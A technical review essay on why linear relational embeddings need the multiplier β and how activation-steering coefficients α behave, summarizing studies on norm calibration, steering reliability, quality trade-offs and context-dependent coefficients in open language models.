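$$u \cdot Wv = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} u \cdot J_i v.$$

Averaging Jacobians can't make the prediction weaker in the direction of the actual change than the individual predictions are on average. Suppose the actual change is (2, 0), and two Jacobians predict (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their average, (2, 0), is shorter than either but has the right strength in that direction. If the average is too weak in that direction, the individual Jacobians are already too weak on average. The same argument applies to the matrix term's score for "trumpet" before normalization, because that score is also a plain average.

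So cancellation alone can't explain the shortfall. The Jacobians could still be too weak because each one is accurate only for its own subject. For example, a slope measured at a guitarist may respond to the wrong features of a trumpeter. In that case, each Jacobian would be a poor guide to new subjects even before averaging. Refitting β with one, two, four and eight examples would test whether cancellation is the cause. If it is, β should be close to 1 with a single example and rise as the number grows.

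Averaging may even help. Ostrow and colleagues split each Jacobian into a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to its context. They bound how much of the specific parts remains in the average, using a limit η on how much the specific responses of different contexts overlap. If the specific parts are no stronger than the shared part and η is 0.04, what remains of them is at most a fifth as strong as the shared part. They also warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in it, and illustrate the difference in four open language models.

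### The shared anchor

Writing the map in terms of departures from the examples separates what all subjects share from what is specific to one of them. Rohweder and colleagues use the form

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i F(s_i)}_{\text{anchor}} + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i J_i\,(s - s_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of example subjects. In their account, the anchor dominates when β = 1, and the map returns much the same object for every subject. Raising β strengthens the subject's own contribution.

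This accurately describes what β does, but it doesn't explain why the map needs it, because the model's real outputs contain the same anchor. Suppose the anchor gives two tokens scores of 10 and 7, and a new subject changes them by −3 and +3. The model's scores are then 7 and 10, so the second token wins despite the anchor. If the map's slope captures only a third of the change, the map gives 9 and 8, and the first token wins. If the anchor scores had been 8 and 7, the same slope would have given 7 and 8, and the map would have picked the right token. A strong anchor makes a weak slope more harmful, but the anchor alone doesn't cause the error.

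To find out what each part of the map contributes, Rohweder and colleagues took the bias from one relation and the matrix term from another, with β = 3 throughout. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, and two pairs of relations that share their subjects: the capital and largest city of 22 countries where these differ, and the playing position and sport of 24 athletes. They also tried a matrix term from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", where the braces stand for the subject's name. The table shows how often the top token was the correct answer to the relation that supplied the bias.

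| Relation supplying the bias | Subjects | Own matrix term | Paired relation's matrix term | Neutral prompt | Neutral prompt, wrong subject | Bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 3 | 6 |

The bias for capitals produces 12 capitals when combined with the matrix term for largest cities, as many as with its own matrix term. The bias therefore carries most of the information about which relation to answer, and the matrix term carries facts about the subject that can serve several relations. Neither is enough alone, since the bias without a matrix term produces no capitals. Estimating the bias 500 times from random examples outside the test set gave the same pattern, with slightly lower counts.

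The experiment doesn't show that the anchor drowns out the subject when β = 1, because it used only β = 3, a value chosen after looking at an earlier version with the same athletes and some of the same countries. Even at β = 3, the map produced only 12 of the 22 capitals, all of which the model can name correctly. A dominant anchor doesn't seem to explain some of the errors. The map returned the country's own name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, and Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco. In these cases the subject seems to have strongly influenced the output, but the map extracted the wrong information from it.

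Because Rohweder and colleagues also put β inside the bias, the same symbol names two different operators. At the same β, their map and the original differ by

$$(\beta - 1)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i s_i.$$

If $J_i s_i$ were exactly zero, as Euler's theorem implies for a network whose output doesn't depend on the length of its input vector, the two would be the same. If the unlabelled figures in the working note mean what they seem to, the difference at β = 3 could be as much as a fifth or a quarter of the output vector's length. Rohweder and colleagues also say that the original protocol fitted β separately for each relation, but it used one value per language model. The best values of β from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

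Some repairs in the working note changed the bias but not the matrix term. One dropped $J_i s_i$ from the bias, which should make little difference if that term is nearly zero. Another replaced the bias with a vector built from rows of the unembedding matrix. The map still needed β in both cases. The second result suggests that the problem is not specific to the average output, though the note gives neither the length of the replacement vector nor any scores.

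### Maps that work without β

Increasing β without limit has the same effect as shrinking the bias to zero, which leaves only $Ws$. Xia and Kalita tested this bias-free map on 38 of the 40 relations in a collection of word pairs. For example, the prompt for the pair "fulfill" and "fulfillment" is "To fulfill results in a".

Their longer paper, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, reports that $Ws$ alone was 90 per cent faithful to GPT-J on 14 relations between word forms, compared with 95 per cent for the full map at β = 7. On the other relations, which concern meanings and facts, the scores were 40 and 61 per cent. The gap was larger for the colours of things in Llama-7B, another open model, where $Ws$ scored 19 per cent and the full map 70. Even adding a bias to the unchanged subject vector gave 45 per cent there.

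A plausible reason is that the bias contributes little when the answer is a form of the subject word. Each word in the test has its own answer, so the average output over the examples is little help in predicting the next one. When the answer is a colour, there are only a few possibilities, and the bias can steer the map's output towards them. If this is right, the loss from dropping the bias reflects how much of the answer comes from the relation and how much from the subject.

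The success of $Ws$ on word forms doesn't show that its slope is the right size. Without a bias to compare it with, nobody would notice if the slope were ten times too small. The same applies to the Jacobian lens, which drops its constant term. Rohweder and colleagues built a similar lens to predict which relations have faithful LREs, and dropped the anchor after testing whether it was useful. They chose β on 15 relations and tested it on the other 13. Over 2,000 random splits, the version with an anchor and a tuned β beat the version without them only 1 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to leave β out of a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't apply to the LRE itself, which needs the anchor to specify which question to answer.

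Another way to avoid β is to fit the map to whole differences between subjects instead of measuring slopes at single points. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, do this with ridge regression, which finds the $W$ and $b$ that best reproduce known output vectors while keeping the entries of $W$ small. The data determine the size of $W$ relative to $b$, so there is no multiplier to tune. They score each map by how much closer it brings the direction of the subject vector to that of the object vector. Across 28 relations, this score correlated with the faithfulness of the fitted maps at 0.86 to 0.90 in all four models they tested.

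In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the model's own answers. For example, when asked for the tense of "I will be going to the concert", the model assigns probabilities to "past", "present" and "future". The probe receives only a vector from the sentence without the question, and training minimizes the KL divergence between its probabilities and the model's. On held-out sentences, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B agreed closely with the model's preferred answers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for tense and 0.98 for the language of a sentence.

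The LREs used for comparison were built from Jacobians at five examples, with β tuned along with the layer. They came close to the probe only at judging whether a statement is true, where they did slightly better in one of the two models. So a linear map can sometimes predict the answers even when the Jacobian method fails to find it. This suggests that the affine form is often adequate and that local slopes are a poor way to estimate it.

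The comparison was uneven because the probe had thousands of training sentences while each LRE had five examples, and the LREs needed a different prompt. A trained probe can also find information that the model never uses to answer the question, so its success doesn't show that the model computes the answer linearly.

The tuned values of β also suggest that it doesn't correct a fixed fault in the slope, since such a correction should not depend so much on how varied the model's answers are. Valer and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5. The largest was best in four of the eight combinations of model and relation, so the true optimum there may be higher. The smallest was best for deciding whether a sentence states a fact or an opinion in Gemma-2-2B. That model gives nearly the same answer for every sentence, so a map can do well by relying on the bias.

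### The maps capture broad properties

If the matrix term holds general facts about a subject, a map built for one relation should sometimes work for another. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They used the 47 relations in the original dataset, then 79 relations chosen to include more overlap.

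A map built for one relation often worked for others about the same kind of property. Three relations in the dataset concern the gender that a model associates with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. Their maps were interchangeable, with faithfulness around 0.65 in any combination. The map for occupations even did better on characteristics than the map built for characteristics. Relations about countries and relations about opposites formed similar groups, but maps hardly transferred between groups. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as country or gender, and do not encode specific relations.

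The capital-city experiment complicates this conclusion slightly. A capital and a largest city are both cities in the same country, yet swapping the matrix terms left most answers intact, so the bias can distinguish between two relations whose answers are the same kind of thing. A useful follow-up would check whether the gender maps are interchangeable because their matrix terms are alike, their biases are alike, or both.

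Christ and colleagues also built maps from Jacobians at eight examples, using a formula without β, and got a mean faithfulness of 0.41 on the original dataset. This is close to the 0.43 that Hernandez and colleagues found for the same model at β = 1, although Christ and colleagues scored the maps against the correct answers rather than the model's own. The result is independent evidence that the unscaled map performs poorly.

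### Measuring the slope between two subjects

The evidence leaves two serious explanations. Either the slope is low at every real subject and steep in between, as with saturation, or each Jacobian describes its own subject well and other subjects poorly. Normalization may contribute to either. Measuring the slope at many points between two subjects, such as France and Chile, as well as its total along the path, would distinguish the two explanations. Hernandez and colleagues already compare that total with $W$, so the extra work would be modest.

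The path should be an arc on which the vector keeps the same length. On a straight line between two vectors of equal length, the vector gets shorter in the middle, shrinking to 87 per cent of its original length if the two are 60 degrees apart. Normalization makes the network more sensitive to changes in a shorter vector, which would produce a steep stretch that looks like saturation. On an arc, the toy network from earlier responds equally strongly at every point.

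If saturation is the cause, the response will be weak near both France and Chile and strong between them. If instead the Jacobians are specific to their subjects, the slopes at France and Chile will be large enough to account for the change between them, and only the average slope from other countries will be too small. A second check would be to repeat the measurement with fewer worked examples in the prompt. The model should then be less certain and further from its plateaus, so the best β should fall towards 1 if saturation is the cause.

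## What a steering coefficient does to a model's output

Unlike β, the steering coefficient α partly reflects how strong a change the researcher wants. But it also has a natural value of 1, at which the researcher adds exactly the average difference between texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't. Published values range from below 1 to the hundreds, mostly because papers use different units. Even in common units, α can only go so high, because steering too strongly ruins the text.

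### Building and adding the vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracted one prompt's residual-stream vectors at one layer from the other's. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged such differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise and added the result at every position after the prompt. In its multiple-choice pairs, the two texts differ only in the answer letter at the end.

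Other papers collect the vectors differently. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) took them from the last token of 100 pairs of texts. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) averaged them over all the tokens of 500 generated texts about a concept such as joy. It then subtracted the average for 500 texts on the opposite concept, or 500 texts that the model produced from an empty prompt. These choices affect both the length and direction of the steering vector.

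The case for α = 1 comes from Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They proved that if one fixed vector must move every negative example as close as possible to its positive partner, the best choice is the mean difference $v$. If $d$ is the difference for one pair, the average squared error with coefficient α is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|d - \alpha v|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,|d - v|^2 + (\alpha - 1)^2\,|v|^2.$$

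The error is smallest at α = 1. At α = 2, the steered vectors are as far from their targets as they would be without steering.

Im and Li still tuned the multiplier, choosing a value between 0.5 and 3 for each behaviour on validation data, so their results don't test whether 1 is right. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. The multipliers also aren't comparable across methods in their main comparison, because the mean difference keeps its natural length while two rival methods use principal components (directions of greatest variation) rescaled to length 1. The vectors added by these two methods therefore have a length of at most 3, which may be far too short to matter. The two scored within half a point of each other on all seven behaviours, as one would expect if neither had much effect. The mean difference beat them by 7 to 29 points, but some of that advantage may come from its length.

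### What a value other than 1 can mean

The proof concerns a negative example at one position in one layer, but researchers usually steer a neutral prompt. If the prompt's vector lies halfway between the two averages, α = 0.5 is enough to reach the positive average. Prompting can also reduce the coefficient needed. Braun and colleagues moved the average sentiment of summaries by Gemma 12B to about 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a coefficient of about 1.5. When they also prompted the model for that sentiment, a coefficient of 0.5 was enough.

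Other effects could raise the best value of α. In a text that really is joyful, earlier tokens also carry signs of joy, which later layers use through attention. A vector added at one layer may have to make up for the absence of those signs. But the model's steered output also becomes part of its input, so a smaller α could be enough. Values like 0.5 or 3 are therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the vector.

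Coefficients in the hundreds need a different explanation. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports coefficients of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model, both steered with directions from sparse autoencoders. The table lists these ranges with others that have been published.

| Work | Model and layer | What α multiplies | Values of α |
|---|---|---|---|
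| Im and Li | Llama 2 7B Chat, layer 13 | Mean difference at its natural length | 0.5 to 3 |
| Braun and colleagues | 13 models, middle to late layers | Mean difference at its natural length | −5 to 5 |
| *How Far Can You Steer?* | Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, layers 11 to 19 | Mean difference, rescaled to the average length for that layer | −2 to 2 |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | 11 models, mostly middle layers | Mean difference at its natural length | Up to 200 |
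| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | The same | Normalized mean difference | Up to 2,000 |
| *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* | Llama and Gemma | Direction of length 1 | 8 to 14; 200 to 1,200 |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | Three models | Direction as long as the residual vector | 0 to 1 |

The values of 200 and 2,000 are the ends of plots meant to show what happens under extreme steering, and nobody proposes using them.

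*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) gives the lengths needed to convert between these units. At layers 22 to 24 of a vision-language model, its steering vectors for emotions have lengths of 33 to 59, and the residual-stream vectors have average lengths of 244 to 391. If the steering vector has length 50 and the residual vector has length 350, the same push has a coefficient of 1 as a multiple of the mean difference, 50 as a multiple of a unit vector, and 0.14 as a fraction of the residual vector. Someone who carried a coefficient of 1 from the first unit to the third would push seven times too hard. *FearCaut-Qwen* rejected the third unit because a push that strong was expected to produce degenerate text.

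The steering formula in *Compositional Literary Primitives* divides each direction by its own length, so the coefficient is the length of the added vector in both Llama and Gemma. The difference in coefficients between the two models is therefore unlikely to come mainly from their autoencoders, as the paper claims, even though one stores its directions at length 1 and the other at various lengths. A more likely cause is that Gemma's residual-stream vectors are much longer, which could be checked by dividing each coefficient by the typical residual length.

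### Calibrating by the length of the residual stream

A push of length 20, at right angles to the residual vector, turns a vector of length 100 by 11 degrees and one of length 20 by 45. Norm calibration removes this dependence by stating the push as a fraction of the residual vector's length, usually written η. (*Angular Steering* (2025) goes further and sets the angle directly.)

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured η for unscaled mean differences in five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, with no clear trend by size. With α = 1, a push at right angles to the vector would therefore turn it by 7 to 15 degrees. Calibration removes this more than twofold difference between models.

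Wu and colleagues did not find one value of the steering coefficient η that worked everywhere. They tested whether adding a direction for a concept such as Paris made words about Paris more likely than words about Tokyo, with controls for random and opposing directions. With η = 1 and the layer fixed two thirds of the way through each model, the share of concepts that passed was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, from the smallest model to the largest. When they chose the layer and η using other concepts, the shares rose to 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The comparison isn't exact, because the second test also used more concepts. But the best layer was about 80 per cent of the way through every model, and the effect rose and then fell as η increased.

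*How Far Can You Steer?* allows a rough estimate of how much calibration explains. It measured how much steering increased prediction error on Wikipedia text in 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Within a single model, η had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.94 with this damage. Across all four models together, the correlation was only 0.63, so a linear fit on η explains about 40 per cent of the variance. The same relative push evidently does more damage in some models than in others. These results concern damage rather than the best α, but they would be hard to reconcile with a universal η.

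A coefficient's effect can also differ between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tried a fixed set of coefficients with autoencoder features in a 2-billion-parameter model. Steering collapsed at layer 24, where the typical residual length was 188, compared with 75 at layer 22. The paper attributes the collapse to a push 2.5 times as strong. However, it also describes each coefficient's effect as scaled by the residual length. If so, the push was 2.5 times as long in absolute terms but the same fraction of the residual vector, and calibrating to residual length did not prevent the collapse. At layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, most features needed coefficients larger than any in the set.

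### A model in which the effect of α can be calculated

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied the effect of α in a network simple enough to analyse. Their model gives each context (the text so far) its own vector $h$, which training can set freely, and multiplies $h$ by a matrix to get the logits. It has no attention, normalization or further layers.

They assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that each context contains tokens from only one concept. A next token is more likely if it belongs to the same concept as the context, and nothing else affects its probability. They also assume that training has reproduced these probabilities perfectly. Real text breaks all of these assumptions, but making them leaves α as the only thing that varies.

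For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Adding $\alpha v$ to the context's vector changes the original probabilities $p_0$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar M_\alpha,$$

where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above this average. But steering keeps moving probability to tokens with high $M$, so the average rises and eventually overtakes nearly every token.

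The main theorem is that, as the steering coefficient increases, each token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except that tokens with the highest $M$ always rise and those with the lowest always fall. Tokens of the target concept have a positive $M$ and all other tokens have an $M$ of zero or less, so the other tokens peak earlier.

This example of steering towards joy uses made-up values, where $M$ is 0 for "the", −1 for "sad", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic". Probabilities are percentages.

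| α | the | sad | happy | ecstatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 59 | 20 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | 21 | 39 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 92 |

The probability of "the" peaks near α = 0.8, and that of "happy" peaks near 2. As α increases, the combined probability of the two joyful words, "happy" and "ecstatic", rises from 5 per cent to 22, 60, 90 and 98 per cent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept always follows an S-shaped curve like this one, a rescaled tanh. The curve never falls, even when the model can hardly produce any word but "ecstatic".

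They also derive the cost. Averaged over the training data, the increase in prediction error for small α is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{Var}(M)}\,\alpha^2,$$

where the bar denotes an average over contexts. There is no term in α itself because the trained model was already at its best. Doubling a small α therefore roughly doubles the change in behaviour but quadruples the damage.

In a real transformer, normalization bounds what each later layer adds, while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α increases, the logits approach the unembedding of the normalized steering vector, whatever the prompt was. This limit is the logit lens reading of $v$, and once the logits are near it, increasing α further has almost no effect.

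### Tests on eleven models

The experiments covered 12 concepts in GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models, plus a one-layer network. In every model, the probabilities of most plotted tokens rose and then fell as α increased, while a few kept rising. The most likely tokens at α = 200 were usually related to the concept, such as "sadness" and "despair" for depression, though less often after steering in early layers. Because the plots show the eight most likely tokens at this extreme value, they test the rise and fall of concept words better than they test the claim that unrelated words peak earlier.

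Prediction error, measured on a million tokens of web text, had the expected U shape near zero and levelled off at large α. The predicted S-shaped curve for concepts appeared less reliably. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts and used another language model to judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as more often true than false, with untidy curves for harder concepts such as lying. In one case, Gemma 3 1B's output seemed to become evil at a low α, then less so, then more so again. The judging model had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter prompt removed most of the early rise.

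That judge was also told to accept any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so unusable text can still score high if the concept appears in it.

The theory predicts a useful range of α, in which target words have become more likely but a few of them don't yet dominate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the α at which output degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect within a chosen limit on quality loss. This narrows the search but doesn't determine α, because the peak for each token depends on the context and the simplified model has no layers to choose between. Input-dependent coefficients try to address the first problem. The quality limit is a matter of preference, so no theory can determine it. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, α = 0 was the best choice in 32 of 56 cases when the loss on three benchmarks was limited to one percentage point. With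 a limit of five points, every case had a useful nonzero α.

### Effect against text quality in free generation

Braun and colleagues measured the trade-off between control over sentiment and text quality in summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, usually testing 250 documents per setting. For Llama 1B on news articles, average sentiment was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a steering coefficient (α) of 1 and 0.79 at α = 2. Prompting for positive sentiment gave 0.27. When α was above 2 or below −2, text quality fell substantially in all models, though less so in larger ones.

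The text got worse in two stages as steering strength increased. First, the output included invented facts that suited the requested attribute, especially for sentiment. At higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the steering vector. The repetition is expected as the output approaches the large-α limit, where the prompt no longer matters. The invented facts are harder to explain that way because the text is still fluent and about the article.

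Toxicity had the narrowest range. Quality dropped once α passed 1, but toxic language rarely appeared below 2. Braun and colleagues suspect that safety training is responsible. Combining steering with a prompt produced toxic text at moderate strengths without a complete breakdown in quality.

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), human raters also noticed the decline. They found that emotionally steered text stayed clear up to a strength of about 0.15 and became less clear above it. This limit is lower than Braun and colleagues' partly because the coefficient means something different in each paper. The limit also depends on how many layers receive the vector.

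Standard benchmarks can miss the harm steering does to a model's output. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared trait strength with coherence in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that knowledge and fluency scores did not predict the loss of coherence. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, settings chosen to lower scores by at most three points on three multiple-choice benchmarks still lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 10 points on average, though with only 64 problems, the drop was clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Steering can also lengthen responses. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering towards compassion with a fixed coefficient of 4 or more lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to 1,000, but steering towards honesty did not lengthen them.

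Prompting is a strong baseline for steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steered text and about 88 for prompted text. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that a large enough coefficient could make a model express an emotion or personality trait more strongly than a prompt could, but the quality of the text clearly suffered.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, testing 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. For each method, they picked the factor with the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency. The table shows some results for the 2-billion-parameter model on English prompts, as changes in scores that range from 0 to 2.

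| Method | Factor | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | – | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Mean difference | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Vector trained on preferred responses (RePS) | 14 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Learned direction with a strength that varies by token (A-PSR) | 2 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

On both models, any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also caused more side effects overall. The mean difference did particularly badly, losing almost as much in relevance and fluency as it gained in concept expression. The methods scale their vectors differently, so the trained vector's factor of 14 doesn't mean that it pushed 17 times harder.

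### Would concept directions have a limited range anyway?

Many researchers believe that language models represent concepts as directions, so that adding more of a direction adds more of the concept. If α stops working beyond a certain point, that is only weak evidence against this idea, because softmax and normalization would limit the range over which α works even if the idea were exactly right.

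The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues already shows this for softmax. There, steering changes every logit in exact proportion to α, yet the output still narrows to a few words. Normalization adds a second limit. Suppose a concept is a direction at right angles to the residual vector, and the push goes straight into the final normalization. The normalized vector then has these components, as fractions of its total length:

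| Push η | Turn | Concept | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11° | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 79° | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Raising η from 0 to 1 adds 0.71 of the concept and removes 0.29 of everything else, including whatever the model needs to answer the prompt. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only another 0.27 of the concept and removes another 0.51 of everything else.

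Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured curves with much the same shape in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared the probabilities of two matching answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. The log-odds between the two rose linearly at small coefficients, then levelled off. The pair's total probability, their measure of whether the model could still do the task, was highest near a coefficient of zero and fell on both sides.

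Xu and colleagues explain the decline differently. They propose that normal activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and that later layers can't properly process vectors far from it. Their formula fits most of the curves with R² above 0.95. But it has up to nine adjustable numbers for each preference curve and doesn't include distance from the manifold, so the fit can't be used to distinguish their explanation from normalization.

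Softmax alone can't explain the levelling off, because in the simplified model the log-odds between two tokens keep changing linearly as the coefficient grows. Normalization can, but it probably isn't the only cause. In the toy calculation, pushes of +η and −η do equal damage, but *Steering at the Source* found that coherence collapsed sooner when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. This could happen because the original vector already has a component along the steering direction, or because one side is further from anything the model has learned to process. Comparing pushes that turn the vector by the same angle would help to separate these explanations.

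Failures at moderate strengths are stronger evidence against the idea of concept directions than collapse at high strengths. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, a language model rated free-form answers for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Sycophancy changed as expected, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. The hallucination vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions, so they may represent the choice between two given answers rather than a tendency to invent things. That would be a fault in those particular vectors, and a better direction for hallucination could still exist.

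Xu and colleagues provide evidence that a better direction can exist when the mean difference fails. On a personality-classification task, Gemma-2-9B scored 50 per cent without steering, 53 per cent with the mean difference, and 97 to 99 per cent with vectors trained for the task and added in the same way at the same layer. Adding a single direction was enough to change the behaviour, but the mean difference was not that direction, and no choice of α could have corrected it.

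## When one steering coefficient does not fit every input

Adding αv with the same α everywhere assumes that every input needs the same amount of steering. Suppose a researcher wants to raise the logit of a cheerful answer by 2 relative to a gloomy one. With α = 1, the relative logit rises by 2 on one prompt, rises by 0.5 on another, and falls by 1 on a third. If the effect is proportional to α, the coefficients that achieve the desired change are 1, 4 and −2. The average change at α = 1 is +0.5, so a researcher who looked only at the average would think that the vector works.

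The prompt that needs α = 4 may only need a stronger push. No positive α can help the prompt that moves the wrong way, so something else in $h + \alpha v$ must be wrong for it. The vector could be poor or applied at the wrong layer or token, or the formula could assume the wrong starting point.

### How often a fixed vector backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested mean-difference vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and opinions. They steered with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how fast the logit of the answer that shows the trait rose, relative to the other answer's logit, as the coefficient increased. In several datasets, this relative logit fell for almost half of the questions.

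The answer format explained part of this. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training examples so that the answer showing the trait was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". Steering still worked better towards one letter or word than the other, and the preferred letter differed between datasets. These biases accounted for a large share of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

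Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering moved about a third of questions the wrong way in Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 36 datasets of the same kind, mostly with α = 1, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. A vector unrelated to the trait would also move about 50 per cent of questions the wrong way, so the coefficient is probably not the main problem in the worst datasets.

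Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. For instance, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which is 18 degrees from each, while (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which is 72 degrees from each and represents neither well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same datasets, Braun (2026) concludes that adding a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. That may be right, but scattered differences could also come from a noisy way of collecting the vectors.

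A newer measurement suggests that a larger α doesn't solve the problem of difficult inputs. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at standard strengths. A coefficient of 8 moved nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. This fraction isn't directly comparable with the third that Braun and colleagues found, because it includes prompts that barely move as well as those that move the wrong way.

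### Bad vectors and wrong layers

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, show how easily a bad vector could be mistaken for a bad coefficient. They tried to make three models mention things like dogs or coffee, answer in emoji, or take on some other style or behaviour. They ran the same search over layers and strengths for every vector and changed only where the vectors came from. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour succeeded 47.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19.8 per cent for vectors averaged over the tokens of an answer that already shows the behaviour.

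Ye and colleagues think that the useful information is stronger just before the model produces the behaviour than afterwards. If so, the reliability studies were at a disadvantage, because they usually read their vectors at the answer token. But Braun and colleagues also tried reading at the end of the prompt, before any answer, and the results were not clearly better. Reading from a better position may therefore matter more for free text than for multiple-choice questions.

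The best layer also varies between inputs. According to *Where to Steer* (2026), it was on average 3.8 layers away from the usual fixed layer in Llama 2 7B Chat, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Using the best layer for each input increased the effect of steering by 55 per cent on average. This is an upper bound, because the best layer is chosen after seeing the results. The best of several dozen layers would look better than a fixed one even if the differences between them were noise.

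### Computing the coefficient from the context

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed concept direction $d$ at each layer but let the coefficient depend on the vector being steered:

$$h' = h + (c \cdot h + c_0)\,d.$$

Training sets the vector $c$ and the number $c_0$ separately for each layer. Suppose $d = (1, 0)$, $c = (-0.5, 0)$ and $c_0 = 2$. The push is then 2 if $h$ has no component along $d$, 0 if the component is 4, and −1 if it is 6. Using this formula means assuming that the right strength is an affine function of $h$ and that one direction per layer is enough.

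Hsu and colleagues trained the coefficients on ten prompts with model answers for each of 11 tasks, then tested them on 50 new prompts. They compared the trained coefficients with the best fixed α from a grid search that used the same directions and the same ten prompts. The trained coefficients raised average accuracy from 65.1 to 86.5 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, from 74.4 to 88.0 on Llama-3.1-70B, from 73.8 to 83.6 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.3 to 58.9 on Llama-3.2-1B.

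One experiment shows that keeping α constant is an error in the original formula. The model had to return a record with three fields: a gloomy version of a passage, a cheerful version, and an exact copy. A fixed α has only one sign, so it pushes the whole record towards one mood. None of the 40 values in the grid worked well for both versions. With the contextual coefficient, all four models did well on both and still copied the passage almost perfectly. The same direction worked for both moods, so the constant α caused the failure, not the direction. However, a researcher could also reverse the sign by hand between the two fields, so the test doesn't show that α has to be computed from $h$.

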